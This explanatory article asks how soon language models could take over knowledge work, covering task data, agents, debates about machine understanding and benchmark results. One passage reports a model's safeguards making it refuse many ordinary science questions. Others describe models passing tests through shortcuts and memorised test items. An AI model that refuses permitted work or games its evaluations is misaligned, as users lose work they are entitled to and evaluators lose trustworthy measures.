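# How soon machines may understand and use language well enough to take over knowledge work

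## What the question asks

Knowledge work is paid work whose inputs and products are mainly information, such as law, accounting, research, administration and programming. For most of the history of computing, machines stored, calculated and transmitted information, while people did the reading, writing and judging. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then to follow instructions, now do some of the reading and writing, and they can operate ordinary office software. Informed people differ by decades on how soon such systems could do most professional work without people. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "take over" can refer to several events that could happen years apart.

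### Knowledge work, jobs and tasks

Peter Drucker, the management writer who helped popularise the idea of the knowledge worker, wrote in 1959 of "work that is based on the mind rather than on the hand", in a passage reproduced in *Druckers Dictums*. A distinction he drew in *Knowledge-Worker Productivity* (1999) matters more here. He argued that in manual work the task is given. The car arrives on one line and the wheel on another, and the worker only has to work out how best to put the wheel on. In knowledge work, the worker must first decide what the task is. An engineer with a design to finish also has a report to rewrite and a meeting to attend, and has to decide which comes first.

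A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a drafted contract or a reconciled account. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that one person holds. People can lose many of their tasks and keep their jobs, as happened in an anecdote Drucker tells about nurses at a large hospital. The nurses could not agree on what their task was, but they agreed on what kept them from it: paperwork, arranging flowers, and answering calls from patients' relatives. A floor clerk on a fraction of a nurse's pay could do nearly all of it. Once the nurses were free of these chores, the time they spent at bedsides more than doubled, and far fewer of them left.

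The standard inventory of tasks in the American economy is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that profiles more than 900 occupations. O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks in the August 2026 release, or about twenty per occupation, and each task belongs to only one occupation. Workers in the occupation, or experts on it, rate the tasks for relevance, importance and frequency on scales defined in O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026). Relevance is the percentage of respondents for whom the task is part of the job. Importance is a score from one to five, and frequency has seven steps from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task counts as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0; all others are supplemental.

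Many estimates of exposure, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up, start from these lists and so share their weaknesses. The frequency ratings don't show how long a task takes, and a daily task may take five minutes or five hours. The ratings also differ in age. O*NET's *What's New?* reports new task ratings in the August 2026 release for 205 of the 912 occupations for which O*NET has data from workers or experts. A list of twenty statements also omits much of the work that connects a job's tasks, such as noticing that something needs doing or answering for it afterwards. O*NET records some of this under general activities, like organising and prioritising work, which an estimate that uses only the task list misses.

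O*NET has no label for knowledge work, so researchers define it themselves. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark each of an occupation's tasks as digital or not. They weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and called the occupation predominantly digital if at least 60% of the weighted total was digital. From the occupations that passed, they chose 44 with large total wages, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The 60% threshold is a convention, and an occupation can meet it even if a system confined to a computer can't do 40% of its weighted tasks.

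### From text prediction to agents

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have it compute a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After training on trillions of tokens from books, web pages and computer code, the function can continue almost any text plausibly, including text whose continuation depends on a fact, a sum or the direction of an argument.

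At that stage the model does not reliably do what a user wants. Given a question, it may produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers train it further on examples of instructions carried out well, and then use reinforcement learning. In this step the model produces several answers, each answer is scored, and the algorithm makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Automatic checks are easy to write for code and mathematics but hard to write for client memos, which is one likely reason progress differs so much between kinds of office work.

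The trained model still only turns text into more text. A scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, connects that text to files and programs. Suppose a manager asks for last quarter's travel spending:

1. The scaffold sends the model the request, together with a description of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a line in an agreed format that names a tool, say a file search, and the terms to search for.
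3. The scaffold runs the search and appends the result to the text.
4. The model computes its next output from everything so far, perhaps a command to open a spreadsheet and add up a column.

The loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the scaffold reaches its step limit. An agent is a language model that works this way, taking many steps and using tools such as a browser, files and office software.

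Any test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together, because a better scaffold can considerably improve the same model's work. In tests by Patwardhan and colleagues, more than half of the PDF files produced by GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, contained stray black squares. The researchers then told the agent to turn each finished document into an image and check it, and gave it some further help. The share of agents that inspected their own output rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the proportion of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

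As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They write fluently in most professional styles, work as agents alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their work is still uneven, and a model that can produce a difficult proof may still make up a number in a routine report.

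### Why language seemed to be the key

For decades many researchers expected that machines would master language only when they had mastered nearly everything else. They called such problems "AI-complete". LessWrong's *AI-complete* credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who modelled it on the NP-complete problems of complexity theory. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in the large class called NP, because there is a recipe for translating each of them into it. By analogy, solving one AI-complete problem would solve artificial intelligence as a whole. The Jargon File's *AI-complete*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains the term as "just too hard" and gives two examples, matching human vision and matching human ability to understand and speak a language.

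An office instruction shows why language belonged on the list: "Send the Harris people the same letter as last time, but leave out the part about the deposit." The grammar is simple, but to act on it a reader has to know who the Harris people are, which letter counts as the last one, and whether a later paragraph still makes sense without the part about the deposit. Almost any fact about the world may matter to understanding some sentence. Early programs avoided this problem by dealing only with a very limited subject. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished at MIT in 1971, followed English commands about toy blocks and could do nothing else. As late as 2003, the Jargon File recorded that all attempts at the full problem had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence it seemed to require.

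If that diagnosis was right, a machine that understood language as well as a person would also have the general intelligence needed for the other parts of knowledge work. Since most knowledge work involves taking in language and producing it, solving language would then open most office work to machines at once.

No one has proved the hypothesis. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete because the problems and the conversions between them have exact definitions, but "understanding English" has none. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a formal version, in which a problem is AI-complete if humans can solve it and a fast algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. In practice, as LessWrong notes, people mostly use the label to convey how hard a problem is. Machine translation was once a standard example. Language models now translate routinely, yet people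 still do most office work. Perhaps useful translation didn't require general intelligence, or perhaps ability was never the only obstacle to automating office work.

### Three thresholds

"Take over" may mean that a system can do a task, that it does the task acceptably well for less than the cost of employing a person, or that organisations hand the task to it.

Technical ability is the easiest of these to test. Researchers give a system the materials and instructions, then compare its result with a competent professional's. The difficulty lies in the instructions, because Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each task into the request, and they acknowledge that finding the context and understanding what to work on often takes effort in real work. A system could do well on every task in an O*NET profile and still be unable to answer Drucker's question of what to work on.

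Cost depends less on the price of running the model than on what people must do afterwards. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model first, reviews the output and does the task by hand if the output is unsatisfactory. Let *h* be the cost of the expert's doing the whole task, *m* the cost of running the model, *r* the cost of the review and *p* the probability that the output passes. With a single attempt, the average cost is

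*m* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*,

and this is below *h* only if *p* is greater than (*m* + *r*)/*h*. Take a task of seven hours, the average in their test, and treat the cost of running the model as negligible. If review takes one hour, the model pays as soon as more than one output in seven passes. If the reviewer has to retrace most of the work and needs six hours, more than six in seven must pass. The formula also assumes that the review catches every mistake. Where a missed mistake can lead to a lawsuit, its expected cost belongs in the sum too, and it may be the largest item.

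Handover happens when an organisation starts assigning the task to the system instead of a person. Liability, regulation, customers' preferences, old software and habit all affect it, and capability tests measure none of these. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules and procedures had to change too. Handover can also come too early. A company may give its customers a poor chatbot because it is cheap and the customers suffer the consequences of its errors.

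An organisation may hand over a whole task or only part of the effort. Automation means that a system does the task and no person has to do or repair it. Augmentation means that a person still does the task, faster or better with the system's help. An expert who tries the model first combines the two. If the output passes review, the system has automated the original task, but the expert now has to do the reviewing. The distinction does not settle what happens to employment. If five people with AI assistance can do the work of six, augmentation alone may eliminate a job, unless the lower cost of the work increases demand for it.

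### A paralegal's job, task by task

Paralegals help lawyers by investigating facts, researching the law and preparing documents. They held about 376,200 jobs in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists twelve tasks. The table includes six of them, plus scheduling from the Bureau's list of duties. Its entries are illustrative judgements about a good agent in an ordinary American law firm in late 2026, not measurements.

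| Task | Technical ability | Lower cost at acceptable quality | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research statutes, decisions and articles | Yes, for most questions | Depends on how long it takes to check each authority | Partial: a lawyer answers for every citation |
| Draft routine letters and standard contracts | Yes | Yes: a familiar form is quick to review | Likely, up to the signature |
| Investigate the facts of a case | Online records, yes; paper archives, no | Varies with the case | Partial |
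| Organise exhibits for trial | Sorting and numbering, yes; carrying them to court, no | Yes, for electronic files | Depends on which systems may see confidential material |
| File pleadings with the court | Yes, where filing is electronic | Yes | Unlikely without a person's approval |
| Schedule interviews and depositions | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether witnesses and other lawyers will deal with a machine |
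| Meet clients to discuss the case | Partly, by voice or video | Hard to say: quality is difficult to judge | Unlikely: many clients want a person |

Filing is one of the easiest tasks to give a machine, since it consists largely of completing a form and attaching a document. But a careful firm would be slow to hand it over, because a wrong or late filing can lose a case. An agent can produce a research memorandum in minutes, but much of the saving is lost if someone must then open every decision it cites and read the relevant pages. Such checking will probably be common, since 79% of the paralegals who responded to O*NET's survey said that being exact or accurate was "extremely important" in their work. The survey also found that 75% had face-to-face discussions every day and 73% used the telephone daily, so a good part of the job would remain even if machines did all the drafting.

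The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected in 2025 that AI would make paralegals more efficient at research and document preparation, and that this might reduce demand for them. This is a forecast of augmentation, and its effect on employment could vary with firm size. The Bureau notes that a paralegal in a small firm may work on every part of a case, while one in a larger firm may handle a single phase. A large firm with ten paralegals who mostly prepare documents could manage with fewer, but a small firm with one paralegal would still need somebody to meet the client and get the exhibits to court.

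## Whether language models understand, and whether office work requires it

People called language AI-complete because they assumed that no machine could use it well without understanding it. Models now draft letters and contracts, but researchers still disagree about whether the models understand any of what they write. This dispute matters for the future of office work only to the extent that a lack of understanding would affect the quality of the work. Some sceptical arguments imply that it would, while others could be correct even if the models' work were flawless.

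### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In what became the standard version, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person and may ask about anything, including poetry, arithmetic and chess. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

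*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments, first reported in 2025, in which language models played the game. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited from an online research platform. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, 56% of the time. Without the persona, they chose GPT-4.5 36% of the time and LLaMa 38%. Even then, GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast, since interrogators correctly identified the person only 64% of the time. In a later replication with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose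 GPT-5 59% of the time.

The Turing test was a poor guide to ability at work. GPT-4o won 21% of its games when playing without a persona, while ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules and could not draft a contract, won 23%. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took ignorance as a sign of humanity, and they were often right. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Jones and Bergen think humanlike systems could, without anyone noticing, take over parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations. But most employers don't need to hide that a machine did the work.

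Turing's paper also contains a test closer to an employer's concerns. Examiners, he wrote, already play the game without the second player when they use oral examinations to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well in a sonnet as "a summer's day", and the poet says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the last answer, so prepared replies soon become inadequate. A supervisor does much the same when questioning a junior about a draft.

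### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle denied that any amount of good conversation could settle whether a machine understands. His target in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a kind of program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A reader knows that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated, and the program could give the same answer.

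Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. He doesn't know that he has received a story and some questions about it, or that he is returning answers. Even if nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he would understand no Chinese, yet he would have done everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

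The best-known objection is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. His answer assumes that the man would understand Chinese if a system inside him did. Searle considered whether the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and replied that the Chinese one would know only which symbols follow which. He accused his opponents of begging the question, but they could say the same of him, because what the Chinese subsystem knows is the point in dispute.

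Searle's argument assumes that the machine answers perfectly, so whether or not he is right about understanding, a company that used the room to handle its Chinese correspondence would be satisfied with the work. Searle also did not object to using computers as tools, which may be all an employer wants.

### The octopus and the coconut

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published an argument aimed at language models in particular. It has four steps:

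1. Form is the observable part of language, such as letters or sounds. Meaning, as *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) reports their definition, is a relation between expressions and communicative intents. Those intents usually concern things outside language.
2. A model that learns only from text receives only form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover what the expressions relate to, however much of it there is.
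4. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning.

The argument depends mainly on its third step, which they supported with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it is very good at detecting patterns and learns to predict one speaker's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It manages small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. In the version retold by Piantadosi and Hill (2022) in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, the octopus also cannot pick out a coconut from a set of objects.

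Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predicted failures that other people could see. Their bear example has not held up well, because a current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender can correctly reply that the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while models learn from the writing of millions, many of whom have written about bears. But the defender then concedes that enough text can replace experience for a great many practical purposes, and office work is among the best documented human activities. The coconut is a better example, because a system that has only processed words has no direct way to connect a word with an object in front of it.

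Piantadosi and Hill dispute the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and a thing. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people can reason about a king of San Francisco although there isn't one. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to a set of objects. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because someone pays for it to have a letter delivered. They favour conceptual role theory, in which a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, such as a stamp's relations to payment, letters and delivery. Text carries information about those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. As evidence, they cite a model that recovered much of the structure of human colour space from text alone, and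 other work that needed only a few examples to align a model's structure with real colours.

They don't claim that models have all of human meaning, and they concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, just as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the concept of water. Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that reference requires personal contact with the thing referred to. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it because they belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that models may gain the ability to refer from the same community, through its texts.

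Bender and Koller's conclusion covers only systems that learn from form alone, and the leading models no longer do. Developers also train them on images with accompanying text, which connects "coconut" with the look of a coconut. When an agent searches a folder, the result depends on what is in the folder, not on what people tend to write about folders. In reinforcement learning, code that fails to run gets a low score even if it looks plausible. The change is especially large for office work, where many words refer to digital things. "The March invoice" refers to a file, which an agent can open to read the total.

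Images and tools weaken the octopus argument but not Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle considered a robot with a camera and motors, and answered that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols he couldn't read.

### Evidence from inside a model

If meaning lies in relations between internal states, as Piantadosi and Hill hold, nobody can rule it out without examining the model's internal states as well as its training data. The board game Othello offers a clean test case. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the whole position, but working out that position requires tracking every change.

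For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. The model was never given the rules or shown a board, yet more than 99% of its predicted moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). To test whether it had picked up superficial patterns in the lists or was keeping track of the position, Li and colleagues trained separate classifiers, called probes, which successfully inferred what was on each square from the model's activations (the numbers inside it).

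A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations in the middle of a game to match a slightly different board. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that this confirms that the internal board plays a causal role in the predictions.

Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, had done badly in the first study. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues traced the failure to the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Linear probes work when they use these labels. The probe in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) converts 512 activations into three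 scores for each of the 64 squares, for the player's piece, the opponent's piece and empty. Nanda and colleagues could also steer the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. They found hints of several separate mechanisms for the end of the game, so the model may not follow a single procedure throughout.

Later work has treated these results as evidence about understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from them that a language model can update an internal picture as the situation changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) analyses the case more formally, with the game as a target system, a hidden model of it inside the network, and conventions that link each move token to a square.

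Othello-GPT refutes the claim that a system trained to predict the next token can learn only surface statistics. Its implications for office work are less clear. The model has 25 million parameters and a single task, and the experiments do not show that a commercial model represents something like a company's accounts as accurately. Othello is also unusually easy to model, because the rules never change and the moves fully determine the position on the board. However good its internal model, a system cannot track facts that its inputs leave open, and an email thread rarely establishes what a client agreed to on the telephone.

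### What an employer needs

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) found the field almost evenly divided. It cites a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey shows how researchers view the philosophical question, but its wording excludes models that learn from images and tools.

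Mitchell and Krakauer divide the debate into three questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in language models? If it isn't, do the models form anything like the concepts and causal models that people use? If they don't, could statistical correlations on a huge scale produce equivalent abilities? Searle belongs with those who see a category error, as do people who regard a language model as a compressed library. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* poses a problem for the library view, since models seem able to use new names for new things. The Othello experiments bear on the second question. An employer could consider only the third, because office work requires the abilities, whether or not they come from understanding.

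To check whether the abilities are equivalent, an employer could use the framework proposed in *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which lets evaluators vary the questions, answers and explanations by which they judge. The firm could draw its questions from its own past cases and decide which mistakes it cannot accept. If the true rate of such mistakes is *e*, the chance of seeing none in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is about 5%, so 300 cases without such a mistake are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. This test requires no theory of meaning, but it does assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

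That assumption is where understanding might matter after all. Suppose a company changes its financial year halfway through a merger. A bookkeeper who knows the reason for each step in closing the monthly accounts can work out what to do, while one who knows only the steps will probably repeat them. Mitchell and Krakauer similarly expect large statistical models to do best where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to keep the advantage where knowledge is scarce and causes matter. Of the sceptical arguments, employers should take this one most seriously, because it predicts errors in unfamiliar cases, which anyone can check for. In its broadest form it already looks too strong, because AI systems have solved open mathematical problems that had no published solutions to imitate. A narrower version, that performance drops unpredictably when a familiar task changes in an unfamiliar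 way, is still plausible and has to be tested task by task.

Employers usually do less testing when they hire people. If a candidate can explain one difficult case, the interviewer assumes that she can handle others like it, which is mostly sound because human abilities tend to be correlated. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that tests that reliably indicate general ability in people may not do so in language models, which can sometimes reach the right answer through shortcuts that no person would notice. A model that explains an accounting rule perfectly may therefore still misapply it. An employer also has to test whether the model can apply the rule, using more cases, and more unusual ones, than a job interview would include.

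Other sceptical arguments concern experience. A language model can use the word "tickle", to take Mitchell and Krakauer's example, but it has never felt one. Processing an invoice doesn't require such experience. But its absence may matter to a widow settling her husband's estate who wants to speak to somebody who knows what grief is, even if the machine's advice is just as good and its manner just as kind. Better performance would not remove her objection, because she objects to the machine's lack of experience.

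## Tests of language understanding

Most published evidence about language ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers write the questions, settle the answers in advance and report the share that a model gets right, usually next to a score for people. On most of the best-known tests since 2018, models have started well below people and caught up within a few years. The tests then became saturated, meaning that the leading systems scored too high for the test to separate them. Models that saturate a test may have acquired the ability it was meant to measure, or they may have found another way to get the answers.

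### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test that would be easier to mark and harder to game. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom took part in its history, recount that history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

The best-known schema begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Asked what "it" refers to, readers say the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase. Only that word has changed, so readers must be using it together with some knowledge of how objects fit into containers. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", gives the same answer for both versions and is wrong for one of them. Since testers use one sentence from each pair at random, such a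 rule should score 50%, while people score about 95%.

Levesque also barred pairs that word associations could solve. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant would break this rule, since pills can't be pregnant. These rules made schemas hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour, and the most widely used version had only 273 sentences.

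At the only formal contest, in 2016, six systems tried 60 related pronoun problems, and the best got 58% right. In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. Both teams took a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and trained it further on similar pronoun problems, without anyone having to write down facts about things like trophies. Kocijan's system hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two candidates in its place.

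Some of the sentences were easier than Levesque had intended. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 that simple word statistics could solve, such as one that only requires knowing that people repair roofs and not trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at random on the rest would average only 57%, so these sentences can't account for a score of 90%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues more broadly blamed lenient scoring, other flaws in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for all three. One stricter scoring method gives credit only when a system gets both sentences in a pair right. Random guessing then averages 25%, and the nearest-noun rule scores zero.

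The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would beat the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right, and that solving schemas is no substitute for common sense in general. They also complained that language models often produce nonsense, but they were writing in 2022 about much weaker systems than today's. The concession is less dated, because it concerns what one narrow test can show about a broad ability.

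### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

Later benchmarks were designed to be broader. GLUE, which Alex Wang and colleagues released in 2018, averaged scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. One of the nine reused Winograd schemas. SuperGLUE followed a year later with eight harder tasks. MMLU, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, tests school and professional knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to virology. GPQA, from 2023, has science questions that skilled non-experts struggle to answer even with a search engine.

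| Benchmark | Format | Human baseline | Early model score | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | Nine tasks on sentences and pairs of sentences | 87.1 | About 70 | Models passed the baseline in mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | Eight harder tasks, several with short passages | 89.8 | About 71 | Models passed the baseline by January 2021 |
| MMLU (2020) | Nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects | About 90% for experts (an estimate); 34.5% for online workers | 43.9% (GPT-3) | Scores levelled off a little above 90% |
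| GPQA (2023) | 448 four-option science questions; the "Diamond" subset has 198 | 65% for experts; 34% for skilled non-experts with web access | 39% (GPT-4) | Models passed the experts in 2024 and reached 96.3% on Diamond in 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions | None for the whole exam | 2.7% (GPT-4o) to 8% (o1) | At least 60.9% without tools in 2026 |

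The human baselines are not comparable with one another. GLUE's baseline came from online workers with brief training, and MMLU's expert figure is an estimate, since no group of experts took the whole test. The 65% on GPQA comes from people who held or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field.

Errors in the answer key can also limit scores near the top. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which is probably one reason scores stopped rising where they did. GPQA Diamond has so few questions that a gap of one percentage point between two models amounts to two questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page kept by an independent testing firm, lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven questions wrong.

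Even these figures depend on how testers count refusals. Anthropic's safeguards made Claude Fable 5 decline many science questions, and testers could let an older Claude model answer those instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score in one firm's tests fell from 93% to under 60% when refusals counted as failures. The lower figure would matter more to a laboratory choosing a model.

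*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to build a written exam that would remain useful over time. Epoch AI, a research group, counts nearly 1,000 contributors, all specialists, from more than 500 institutions, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, says an audit removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

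A web article, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), records early scores of only 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, and notes that the designers set out to defeat every system then available. The scores were therefore low partly because of how they chose the questions, and the rise since then, though large, overstates how much models improved. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 questions without images, and Vellum, a software company, quotes Anthropic's figures for the later Fable 5.1 as 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. Nobody knows how high a perfect expert would score, because some of the official answers may be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

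Evaluators have been retiring these tests quickly. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that Artificial Analysis had dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from the index it uses to rank models. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 of its questions and removed its own long-document test. A quarter of the new index covers knowledge work, and those tests use files, business software and long documents instead of exam questions.

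### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers found shortcuts by removing information that should be necessary to answer correctly. In a natural language inference task, the system reads a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "The man is asleep". It must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Without the premise, a system should not get much more than a third of the answers right.

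In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on one widely used dataset and 53% on another. When asked for a contradiction, the people paid to write the hypotheses often used words like "nobody" and "never", and the classifier learned to associate those words with contradiction. Any system trained on the same data could do the same, and so earn part of its score without inference.

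HANS, a test that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, checks whether models use a different shortcut, which is to assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. Google's BERT, a leading model of the time, had scored about 84% on an ordinary inference test. On the HANS items where the correct answer was no, it got fewer than one in five right, while random guessing would have got half. Adding similar examples to its training data fixed most of these errors, which suggests that they came more from the data than from any fixed limit of the model.

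Neither result is strong evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026. BERT had learned the task from one dataset, including patterns specific to that dataset. Developers now train models on far more varied material, and they don't usually report HANS scores. The hypothesis-only result is about the dataset itself, so it is still a reason to doubt any model's high score on that dataset.

Rewording has remained a problem for longer. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, which lowered most models' scores somewhat. They then added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five kiwis. Even OpenAI's o1-preview, built for reasoning, lost more than 15 percentage points. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical examination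 questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by about 9 points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3. Some of that drop is to be expected, since ruling out every other option is harder than recognising a familiar diagnosis, but a doctor who knew the material would not lose 38 points.

The smaller losses of reasoning models suggest that the weakness is shrinking, but evaluators still test for it. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index, which rates models on workplace judgements such as sorting documents, includes a component that checks whether a decision stays the same after someone moves or rewords the options or negates the question. People in an office may phrase the same request in many ways, so an inconsistent model would be a nuisance even if its average score were excellent.

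### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers collect text from the web and researchers publish their benchmarks there. A contaminated model's score may reflect memory instead of the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

There are several ways to detect it:

- A developer with access to the training data can search it for long strings of words that also occur in the test. This misses translations and paraphrases.
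- An outsider can give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it reproduces the second half word for word.
- If the model's probabilities are available, a tester can compare the published order of the questions with random orders. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find the published order more probable.
- Researchers can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that does much better on the old ones has probably seen them, or has had a lot of practice on close relatives.

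Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page of a test of factual knowledge, gives an example of the last method, since part of its question set had been public and part private. Across 86 models, scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991, and the average model scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Widespread memorisation would have made scores higher on the public questions. The average could hide one or two models that had memorised answers, but the high correlation makes it unlikely that any gained much from doing so.

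The usual precaution is to keep questions or answers secret. Private material made up about 20% of the Artificial Analysis index in mid-2026, 40% after the September revision and 60% after the October one. But outsiders can't check a private test for the sort of errors they found in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam.

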